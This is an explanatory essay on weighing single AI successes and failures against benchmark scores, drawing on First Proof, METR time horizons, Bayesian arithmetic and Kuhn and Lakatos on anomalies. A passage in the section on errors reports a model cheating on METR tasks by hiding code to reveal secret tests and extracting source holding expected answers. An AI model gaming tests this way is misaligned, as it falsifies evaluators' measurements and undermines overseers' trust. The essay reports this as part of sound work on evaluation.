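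Sceptics can also name tasks in advance. If a critic says in January that no chatbot will manage a certain task by June, and in June none does, the failure is better evidence than one he found by trying tasks until a chatbot failed. It is stronger evidence if that was his only prediction than if he made forty and mentions only the ones that came true.

### Fixed lists, known budgets and published failures

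If researchers choose the problems before the run and publish every outcome, readers can see how many attempts the successes came from. Mathematicians have been trying this since February 2026 in a project called First Proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first batch, ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten but kept the answers encrypted for a short time while others tried.

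OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems and posted its proof attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so readers could see the failures as well as the successes. Experts judged about five correct, according to Liu. But the organisers did not grade the solutions and could not check how much human help the entrants' systems had received.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tighter rules for the project's second batch of problems. The organisers ran all the tests themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help after the problems were entered. They accepted only systems that called publicly available models. About thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The project published the solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the costs.

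Four systems took part, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Other papers repeat that figure as a measure of what current AI can do, but it combines the results of all four systems, and any single system may have solved fewer. None of the four solved Problem 4, in geometry, and the report describes that failure as plainly as the successes. It also describes flaws in the successes that a count would hide. Several solutions to Problem 2 reused phrasing and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, which the organisers say would have counted as plagiarism if a human had done it.

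The second batch had a mild filter. Before the test, the authors tried their problems on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, and none of those models solved any of the ten that stayed in. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because the answers followed quickly from published work. The project's weakness is its small size, since seven out of ten is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Jiang and colleagues advise against combining the batches to get a larger sample because the rules differed.

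A fixed list of problems also needs upkeep, because a later model could score well by recalling proofs from its training data. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, removed one problem after a second review found that its answer was already in the literature. It also moved four others that had been resolved during 2026 to a separate set for testing whether a system can rediscover a known result.

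First Proof requires public models, which leaves out the systems behind most of the year's headlines. OpenAI's unit distance, August and October results all came from models that outsiders could not use at the time, so only OpenAI could count the failures. In September nine mathematicians formed an independent group, AGMAI, to advise AI companies on how to release such results. Its members include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both commented on the unit distance proof.

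The group asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused, saying it needs to evaluate its internal models to improve them. It can do that and still publish the problems and the budget for each beforehand, then report every failure afterwards. Releasing the figure of 4,000 was a step in that direction and let outsiders estimate a rough success rate for the first time.

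## Weighing a case against a benchmark score

Unlike a screenshot of one answer, a benchmark has a fixed list of tasks and a full count of the failures. If a chatbot that scores 90% on a test gives somebody a foolish answer, it is sensible to trust the score and disregard the answer when estimating how often the chatbot fails on tasks like those in the test. But the score covers only the tasks that the test's makers thought to include, and one failure on a different kind of task can be good evidence that they left something out.

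### What the average estimates

A benchmark average estimates how likely a system is to succeed on a task from the same source as the test's tasks, with the same test setup, on the date of the test. Burden calls this performance-oriented evaluation, as opposed to evaluation that tries to measure an underlying capability. For a program that solves mazes, a performance score is the share of mazes it solved, while a capability measure might be the largest maze it can reliably solve. If the testers replace some large mazes with small ones, the performance score rises but the capability measure stays the same.

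The score also has a random error, because a different sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. If a system has a chance p of getting each of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The system's true success rate on such questions is therefore probably between 87% and 93%. One more right or wrong answer would barely change this estimate, as the calculation with the beta distribution showed.

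Companies often advertise differences that are no larger than the random error. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, published in July 2024 by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, examines several announcements. In one, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Each score has a standard error of nearly 0.3 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.4 points.

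The date of a score and the setup of the test can affect a comparison more than chance does. Anthropic had compared Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, and Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Later OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on the same academic test, but it had let GPT-4o reason step by step while the rival models had to answer directly. When GPT-4o also answered directly, it scored 87.2%, a difference of 1.5 points, which is more than five times the standard error.

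### Errors that a longer test does not remove

Adding questions shrinks the standard error, but some errors stay the same size however long the test is. Faulty questions are one source of such error. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives about 5% as the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Stanford HAI's article on this research, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), instead reports an estimate that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws, but the share of questions is the safer figure to rely on. Even that share depends on who does the checking, since the labels used in the paper's own experiment marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, or nearly 9%.

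Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for questions that strong models miss and weak models get right. Such questions are suspicious because, if a test measures a single ability, models that do well overall should also do better on each question. Experts then read the flagged questions. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 84% of them had evident flaws. In one case, the grading software accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". After other researchers removed the bad questions from GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

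Bad questions distort high scores most. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test that wrongly rejects its correct answers to 5% of the questions. On the sound questions it scored 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, so half of its apparent failures came from errors in the test. The gap of nearly five points is more than three times the standard error for 500 questions, and the gap would be just as large with 50,000.

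Contamination, by contrast, raises the score. If a model remembers the answers to 100 of the 500 questions and gets 450 right in total, its score is 90%, but it got only 350 of the other 400 right, or 87.5%. You can find a bad answer key by reading the questions, but you can't find contamination that way.

When a model can exploit the grader, testers must decide how to score the runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another it extracted source code that held the expected answer. METR's result depended heavily on how it treated such runs. For example, suppose a model solves 55 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if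 cheating counts as success, 55% if it counts as failure, and about 65% if the testers discard those runs.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems get nearly everything right. Out of 500 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time misses about five, and a model that is right 99.8% of the time misses about one. The first model fails five times as often, but the scores look the same, and a few bad questions would hide the difference completely. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

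### A benchmark as a theory of ability

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, May 2026) argues that, apart from these measurement errors, what a benchmark measures is itself in doubt, because every benchmark embodies a theory of the ability it is meant to measure. The makers of a reasoning test must decide which tasks count as evidence of reasoning, what good performance looks like and what would show that reasoning is absent. Those decisions amount to a theory of reasoning, and the test cannot detect anything the theory leaves out.

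According to Kalaitzidis, this does lasting harm because people then assume that success on the test transfers to the wider ability, developers train systems to succeed on the test, and researchers gradually come to use the ability's name for whatever the test rewards. The resulting systems do well under the test's conditions but can fail outside them, where nobody is measuring. This claim goes further than Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, the score becomes a worse measure of an unchanged ability, whereas Kalaitzidis thinks that people's idea of the ability changes too.

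The paper's main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for AI that learns by itself. They complain that present systems learn essentially nothing after release. Kalaitzidis agrees, but objects that their test of the new design measures results such as how many tries a system needs to reach a set standard. A system that never changes after training might reach the standard quickly because its training had covered similar tasks, and the test could not distinguish it from one that had learned from its mistakes. Kalaitzidis proposes that evaluators first work out what any system with the claimed ability would need, then check whether a system without it could still pass.

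A benchmark almost certainly depends on a theory, and Jo and Wilson reached much the same view from the testing of people. It is less clear that a good test has to identify the mechanism inside the system. If a system copes with new situations as well as a real learner would, most of its users will not care how, and Millière and Rathkopf would suspect mechanistic chauvinism in the demand for a particular mechanism. Burden holds that evaluation is meant to predict how a system will behave after release. Kalaitzidis accepts prediction as the deciding test, writing that the proposed method should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well. An audit of one proposal cannot settle whether they do, so for now the useful part of the argument is its warning about what benchmark scores miss.

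### How scores compare with real work

One response is to test systems on work that somebody paid for. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

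Scores on the index rose so quickly that anyone who read in late 2025 that AI agents fail at 97% of freelance jobs, and still believed it a year later, was wrong by a wide margin. Yet a high score on another benchmark guarantees little about freelance work. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with adapted software, but produced acceptable work on about one freelance project in five.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reports a similar gap. Six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Matching an employee is harder than matching a freelancer because employees know their organisation's habits and past decisions.

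METR takes a different approach and expresses a model's success on tests in units of human time. It proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), on the grounds that nobody knew what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes several attempts at every task. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

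log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which happens when log₂ t = α/β. With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same model would have a 73% chance of completing a task that takes a person 32 minutes and a 27% chance of completing one that takes 128 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project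 would be quicker.

An AI system with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Its average failure rate across all the tasks is then 50%, but if it fails once on a task picked at random from the full set, the chance that it will fail again on that task is 5/6, or 83%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If every task's success rate had matched the average curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures,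 but the actual figure was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well across the whole range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for it. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two jumps cover the same distance on METR's chart, and reading them as equal gains in ability assumes a theory about difficulty of the kind Kalaitzidis describes.

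*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) more loosely describes tasks of this length as about a working week for a person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of about ten.

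According to the rest of the update's title, capabilities are getting harder to measure. The old set no longer had enough long tasks, and METR had already warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to give to people, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal reports. Errors in those times cause errors in the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the older results with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, which is about four months of progress at the present rate, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

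Tasks that call for judgment are harder still to measure, since no program can mark them. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use. Its staff graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz described them as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

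Companies have begun to publish results from their own offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

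In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam used these figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that benchmark-based charts greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates for the same models from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

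The gap is probably real, since METR's own tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, but its size is doubtful. The long estimates come from Naam, not METR. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, and he acknowledges the objection that the index may not suit this purpose. He also considers the objection that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible as stated, even a perfect agent would succeed on at most 75% of them, so it would have no 80% horizon. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may delegate harder ones as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

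### A failure that the average did not predict

A single case can reveal a gap in a benchmark's coverage with less effort than these studies require. Suppose a reader uses a chatbot to copy figures out of business documents, and it fails on 5% of a benchmark of such documents. She wonders how it handles documents with handwritten corrections. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the benchmark contained nothing like them and that the chatbot fails on 60% of them. Otherwise, she expects it to fail on 5%. Before she tries any, her expected failure rate for these documents is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10.5%.

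She then tries the first one that comes to hand, and the chatbot gets it wrong. The failure is twelve times as probable if the benchmark missed this kind of document, because 60% is twelve times 5%. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that the benchmark missed it:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06/0.105 = 57%.

Her expected failure rate on such documents rises from 10.5% to 0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 5%, or 36%.

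Meanwhile, the overall average barely moves. If the benchmark had 500 documents and 25 failures, adding hers would raise the failure rate from 5.0% to 5.2%. If handwritten corrections appear on 2% of the documents she handles, the failure rate she should expect over all her work rises from 5.1% to 5.6%. If they appear on 30%, it rises from 6.7% to 14.4%, and a chatbot that looked good enough may no longer be worth using.

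All this assumes that she tried one document and would have noticed a success as readily as a failure. If a stranger had tried many such documents and posted a failure when he found one, his post would be much weaker evidence, by the selection formula given earlier.

| How the failure came to light | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the benchmark missed this kind | Expected failure rate on this kind |
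|---|---|---|---|
| No failure yet | | 10% | 10.5% |
| One attempt, not selected | 12 | 57% | 36% |
| At least one failure in 5 attempts | 4.4 | 33% | 23% |
| At least one failure in 20 attempts | 1.6 | 15% | 13% |
| At least one failure in 100 attempts | 1.0 | 10% | 10.5% |

If someone tries a chatbot a hundred times and posts a failure, the post should barely change a reader's estimate of how often the chatbot fails. A chatbot that fails 5% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in a hundred attempts, as would a less reliable one.

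A single case adds little to a benchmark average as an estimate of how often a model succeeds, because the average already rests on hundreds of cases. The case is more useful as a sign that the average may not apply to that kind of task, since the other cases provide little evidence about that.

A single failure is stronger evidence of a gap in the benchmark's coverage when the benchmark score is higher. If the chatbot had failed only 1% of the benchmark's tasks, her one failure would have been sixty times as probable under the worse hypothesis, and the chance of a gap would have risen from 10% to 87%. When a system fails more than half of a benchmark's tasks, as even Claude Fable 5.2 does on the Remote Labor Index, a failure is likely anyway and is almost no evidence about coverage.

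The answer depends heavily on the 10% she began with. If she had given the gap a 1% chance, the failure would have raised that chance only to 11%, and her expected failure rate from 5.6% to 10.9%. She can do better than guess by reading the benchmark's questions. If they include 50 documents with handwritten corrections, and the chatbot misread only two, the failure she saw is one more miss on a kind of task that the average already covers. The proper reply to a vivid failure is to show that the benchmark contains many tasks of the same kind, rather than quote the overall score.

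She also has to name the kind of task before she sees the failure, or have a reason for choosing it that doesn't depend on the failure. Otherwise she could describe the failure so narrowly that no benchmark includes anything like it, for example as an invoice from a Portuguese supplier dated on a Tuesday. If she would have been just as ready to suspect fifty other features of the document, she has to divide the 10% among all of them. She has an independent reason to suspect handwriting, since it is harder to read than print.

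She can easily test the chatbot on another document with handwritten corrections. If it fails, the chance of a gap rises from 57% to 94%, and if it succeeds, the chance falls to 36%. The document should be new because repeated attempts at the same task tend to give the same result, as they did in METR's data.

The same reasoning applies to METR's judgment tasks. METR's horizons come almost entirely from tasks that a program can check, so they offer little evidence about how well models can design a useful test of AI. If METR's staff had graded five designs, and models were as good at this as at tasks of the horizon's length, each design would have had an even chance of being useful, and there would have been a 3% chance that none was. Five failures out of five would therefore be decent evidence that the horizons do not extend to this sort of work, even though they would barely change the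 horizon estimates themselves.

### A strong demonstration and a low score

The same arithmetic applies to a success when the benchmark score is low. A system that succeeds on 5% of a test's tasks and then completes a different kind of task on its first attempt may well be good at that kind. If the reader had thought there was a 10% chance that the system succeeds on 60% of such tasks, and otherwise expected it to succeed on 5%, she should now raise that 10% to 57%.

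People usually choose which demonstrations to show, and an agent with a low benchmark score can still produce many successes to choose from. The best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. At that rate, anyone who ran it on 100 similar projects would have a 92% chance of getting at least one piece of professional work. A demonstration of that work would be genuine, even though the agent failed 97.5% of the time.

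When a system succeeds on a question much harder than those in the test, luck may not be the best explanation. In the model of testing that Truong and colleagues rely on, the log-odds of a right answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. A system that gets 5% of average questions right has log-odds of about −2.9 on them. On a question two units harder, the log-odds are about −4.9, so it should succeed about once in 140 attempts. Suppose a reader allows a 2% chance that the answer leaked into the system's training data, which would make success certain. She allows another 2% chance that the test badly understates the system, perhaps because of a poor setup, and that its real chance of success is 50%. If the system then succeeds at the first attempt, the probabilities become about 54% for a leak, 27% for an understated system and 19% for luck.

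The demonstration is a good reason to think that something is wrong with either the score or the demonstration itself, but a weak reason to think it is one rather than the other. Truong and colleagues treat the same kind of mismatch, a weak model getting a hard question right, as a sign of a bad question. Testing the system on a new problem of equal difficulty can distinguish between the explanations. A system that had memorised the first answer would have only a 1 in 140 chance of solving the new problem, while a system whose score understates its ability would have a 1 in 2 chance. If the system solves it, the probability that the score understates its ability rises to 96%.

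Sometimes a benchmark score and a demonstration are both right. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's list is a fair estimate of its chance of resolving a conjecture drawn at random from that list, but a poor estimate for the conjecture it resolved in all six attempts.

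## When a run of cases should overturn a whole view of AI

A broad view of AI, such as the view that chatbots only imitate reasoning, is harder to test than a success rate. If someone blames some other assumption every time a case goes against her view, no run of cases could persuade her that she was wrong. Philosophers of science faced the same difficulty when they asked why physicists kept Newton's theory for more than two centuries, despite known conflicts with observation, and then gave it up.

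### Why scientists live with anomalies

An *anomaly* is an observation that conflicts with what a theory or outlook predicts. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that every theory faces anomalies at all times. Scientists usually treat them as puzzles to solve within the theory, and when someone fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the earth. Nobody took proposals to change the law of gravity very seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics.

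Kuhn called the framework that scientists in a field share a *paradigm*, and he argued that they never give one up because of anomalies alone. They abandon it only when another is ready to replace it, after comparing both with nature and with each other. He doubted there was a general rule for when an anomaly should start to worry scientists, but he noticed some circumstances in which it often does. The anomaly may call a basic principle into question, or it may get in the way of something practical, as errors in earth-centred astronomy did for calendar makers. It may also have resisted good attempts to explain it for a long time.

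By these criteria, miscounting letters is a small anomaly for the view that chatbots can reason. Few people need a chatbot to count letters, and models do it much better when given time to reason. Their tendency to state falsehoods confidently is a larger anomaly, because it limits what people can safely use them for and years of work have not removed it.

### Hard core and protective belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted much of this history but thought Kuhn had reduced changes of outlook to crowd psychology. He proposed a more demanding standard in a long 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He imagines a physicist who finds a planet straying from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the unseen planet,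 and a satellite goes up to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Any of these discoveries would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. If none is made, people forget the matter and don't count it as a refutation.

Lakatos therefore proposed judging whole *research programmes* instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core*, which in Newton's case was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Around the core is a *protective belt* of assumptions that scientists can change, such as the number of planets or how air bends light. When the observations of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, disagreed with Newton's theory of the moon, Newton taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his data.

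A programme is *progressive* if each change to the belt predicts some new, unexpected fact and observation confirms at least a few of these predictions. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain what has already gone wrong. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom went through both phases. Early on, some spectral lines that it predicted never appeared. Wolfgang Pauli explained the gaps with a new principle about electrons, which also reshaped the theory of the periodic table and predicted facts that nobody then knew. Later the theory gave the wrong formula for the light from two-atom molecules. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1) only because it fitted the observations, and Lakatos called this change *ad hoc*.

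According to Lakatos, degeneration alone isn't an objective reason to drop a research programme. People have such a reason only when a rival explains the programme's successes and also predicts new facts, as wave mechanics did with Bohr's theory.

Neuroscientists have applied Lakatos's account to neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that attacks that fool a network do not fool people, and some concluded that networks are poor models of vision. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) replied in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. They put in the core the general idea that networks are a good language for theories of the brain, and in the belt particular network designs, training data and learning rules. A failure then shows which part of the belt needs work, and they call such failures signposts. They judge the programme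 highly progressive, though they are judging their own field. Their reading is fair only if someone then makes the repair and the new network behaves as predicted, since otherwise any failure could count as a signpost.

### How long to wait

Lakatos denied that any "instant rationality" could settle a contest between research programmes on the day of an experiment. Kepler's ellipses became decisive evidence for Newton and against Descartes only about a hundred years after Newton cited them. Mercury's orbit was a known anomaly for 85 years before physicists accepted it as a refutation of Newton. Young programmes may also need protection from early rejection. The theory that heat is the motion of particles lagged behind an older approach for decades before overtaking it in 1905. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* says he often insisted that even a degenerating programme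 can sometimes recover.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected, in the same collection, that this advice is empty. Without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard, but any limit is open to the old argument for patience: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Arguments about AI have the same problem, because enthusiasts can always wait for the next model and sceptics for the next blunder.

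Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, answers by adding a third category, the stagnant programme, whose lack of results he excuses. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions. Its own researchers must agree that confirmation is overdue by the standards of their field. It must have no promising competitor. Something outside the researchers' control, such as the cost of an experiment, must prevent a test. And the problem must still be worth the effort. Branahl has fundamental physics in mind, where theorists may wait longer than a career for an experiment. He concedes that any fixed time limit would be open to Feyerabend's objection, and says only that each field has a rough idea of how long is too long.

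Neither side in the argument about AI can excuse keeping a failing view by pointing to a lack of tests or rivals. New systems appear every few months, anyone can test them cheaply, and the two views compete with each other. Believers in scaling who say that only a much larger data centre will settle the matter come closest to having this excuse, because the cost is a real obstacle, but their rivals are still making predictions in the meantime. A failing view must also be given only a short time to recover, because the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every few months.

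Feyerabend's objection also matters less to someone who only wants to know what to believe. For Lakatos, rejecting a programme means deciding to stop working on it, which a scientist has to do at a particular time. A reader can instead lower her confidence gradually, with no deadline.

Suppose she is 90% sure that AI systems have a fixed limit, and she lists ten tasks of different kinds that every current model fails. If there is a limit, she gives the next generation a 10% chance of solving each task, perhaps because developers will patch a few of them. If there is no limit, she puts the chance at 50%. If the new models solve two of the ten, her belief in the limit should rise to 98%. Three would lower it to 82%, four to 33% and five to 5%. So a single round of tests can overturn a firm view, as long as she wrote the list before she saw the results.

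The calculation assumes that the ten tasks are independent. If the models solved five of them because of one change, such as permission to run code, the five successes count as closer to one success, and one would lower her belief only from 90% to 64%. The calculation also assumes that she would not explain the results away. If a sceptic would explain away any success, successes cannot weaken his view, but the failures he collected earlier never supported it either, because he would have held it just as firmly without them. The same is true of an enthusiast who would blame any failure on the prompt.

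### The view that scaling keeps working

*Scaling* means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The core of the scaling view is that general learning methods keep gaining abilities as developers add these resources, without needing a separate invention for each one. Much of the support for this view comes from a 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as the model gets larger.

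Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak version of the view from a strong one. The weak version concerns the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it has not seen. It holds that

loss = a × Cᵏ,

where C is the computing power spent on training, a is a constant and k is a negative number. Early studies found values of k from −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by between 15% and 55%. The weak version would be false if the loss stopped falling, and by mid-2024 it had not. But few people care about the loss for its own sake.

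The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute it, because it leaves open which abilities will appear and when. Some of the surprise may also come from how the abilities are scored. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score a point. If its accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden leap.

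METR's time horizons now supply some of the testable predictions that were missing. Anyone can extend the trend to predict how long a task next year's models will manage, but the trend still doesn't predict which tasks they will manage.

Some enthusiasts did give dates. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that computers able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice were a few years away. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus (2025) quotes him in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, along with Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025.

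The view's most important rescue came in late 2024, when even some investors, such as Marc Andreessen, were saying that models had reached a ceiling. Developers responded by scaling the time models spend computing before they answer. Whether this abandoned the core or only changed the belt depends on what the core was. If it was "make the models bigger", as de Freitas's slogan suggests, the developers gave it up. If it was "general methods plus more resources", they kept it and changed the belt. That change was progressive because it led to the prediction that the same model would do better on hard problems when it had more time, which later tests confirmed.

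In everyday arguments, people usually defend a model that failed by saying "it was only the prompt". That was right about the models Lampinen retested on nested sentences, but a similar defence of the models that failed Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles was largely wrong.

### The view that failures reveal a fixed limit

The rival view is that systems which learn patterns from data lack something that more data cannot supply, such as understanding or the ability to reason with abstract symbols. Its best-known defence is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published in Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

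Marcus relied partly on vivid cases. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. Marcus also described a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that builds a new dungeon each time. A program made of hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. From these cases and from studies of larger models, he argued that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that deep learning might already be near "a point of diminishing returns". He thought developers would probably have to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols.

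Nearly three years later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months...*, Marcus declared the essay vindicated because leading figures now agreed with him that scaling laws are only observed regularities, and because reasoning models were a new technique, as he had said developers would need. He conceded that there had been "one more huge advance" since 2022 and that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. In late 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he described his target as the idea that scaling would lead all the way to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He had said this would never work, and he now wrote that it hadn't.

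| Date | Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Altman: within a few years, computers will think, read legal documents and give medical advice | Chatbots read legal documents and give medical advice, with mistakes |
| March 2022 | Marcus: scaling may be near diminishing returns, and is faltering on reasoning and truthfulness | Wrong about reasoning, but models still state falsehoods with confidence |
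| March 2022 | Marcus: developers will very likely need symbolic methods | Partly right, depending on what counts as symbolic |
| May 2022 | De Freitas: the rest is a matter of scale | Wrong if scale means only size, because developers also needed new kinds of training |
| 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong: in October 2025 the best agent did 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably |
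| February 2025 | Marcus: gains in maths and coding are unlikely to carry over well to the open-ended real world | Mixed: the freelance figure reached 41.3%, but judgment tasks lag behind |

The table lists famous predictions, and people remember the bold ones, so it can't show how often either side is right. Even so, both sides made serious mistakes. Musk's date passed without anything like what he described. The 2022 essay, on the other side, came out just before the largest improvement the public had yet seen, and four years later systems that learn from data were settling mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. Anyone who took the grape juice story as a sign that reasoning was out of reach was wrong.

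Marcus's claim about symbols has done better than his critics allow. The strongest mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, combine a neural network with Lean, which works entirely by symbolic rules. But he also counts DeepSeek's R1 model as a success for his view, because its developers used rules to mark some of its answers during training. If that counts, his prediction was almost bound to come true, so its success is weak evidence for the core of his view. His warning of February 2025 was more useful, because he named the kind of work where models would keep failing. He reasoned that developers can produce unlimited practice problems with checkable answers in mathematics and coding but not elsewhere. METR's finding that models are weaker at designing useful tests than at checkable tasks fits that reasoning well, but their rapid improvement on freelance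 projects does not.

In everyday arguments, sceptics usually explain an AI success by saying "it was only in the training data". That seems to have been right about "strawberry", but it is a weak explanation for the unit distance disproof.

### Does the failure persist, and does it spread?

A reader can judge whether a kind of failure reflects a fixed limit by following it through successive systems. A failure caused by a fixed limit should persist in newer models and appear in other tasks that need the same ability. If the failure shrinks with each generation, it was probably a weakness of the particular systems tested.

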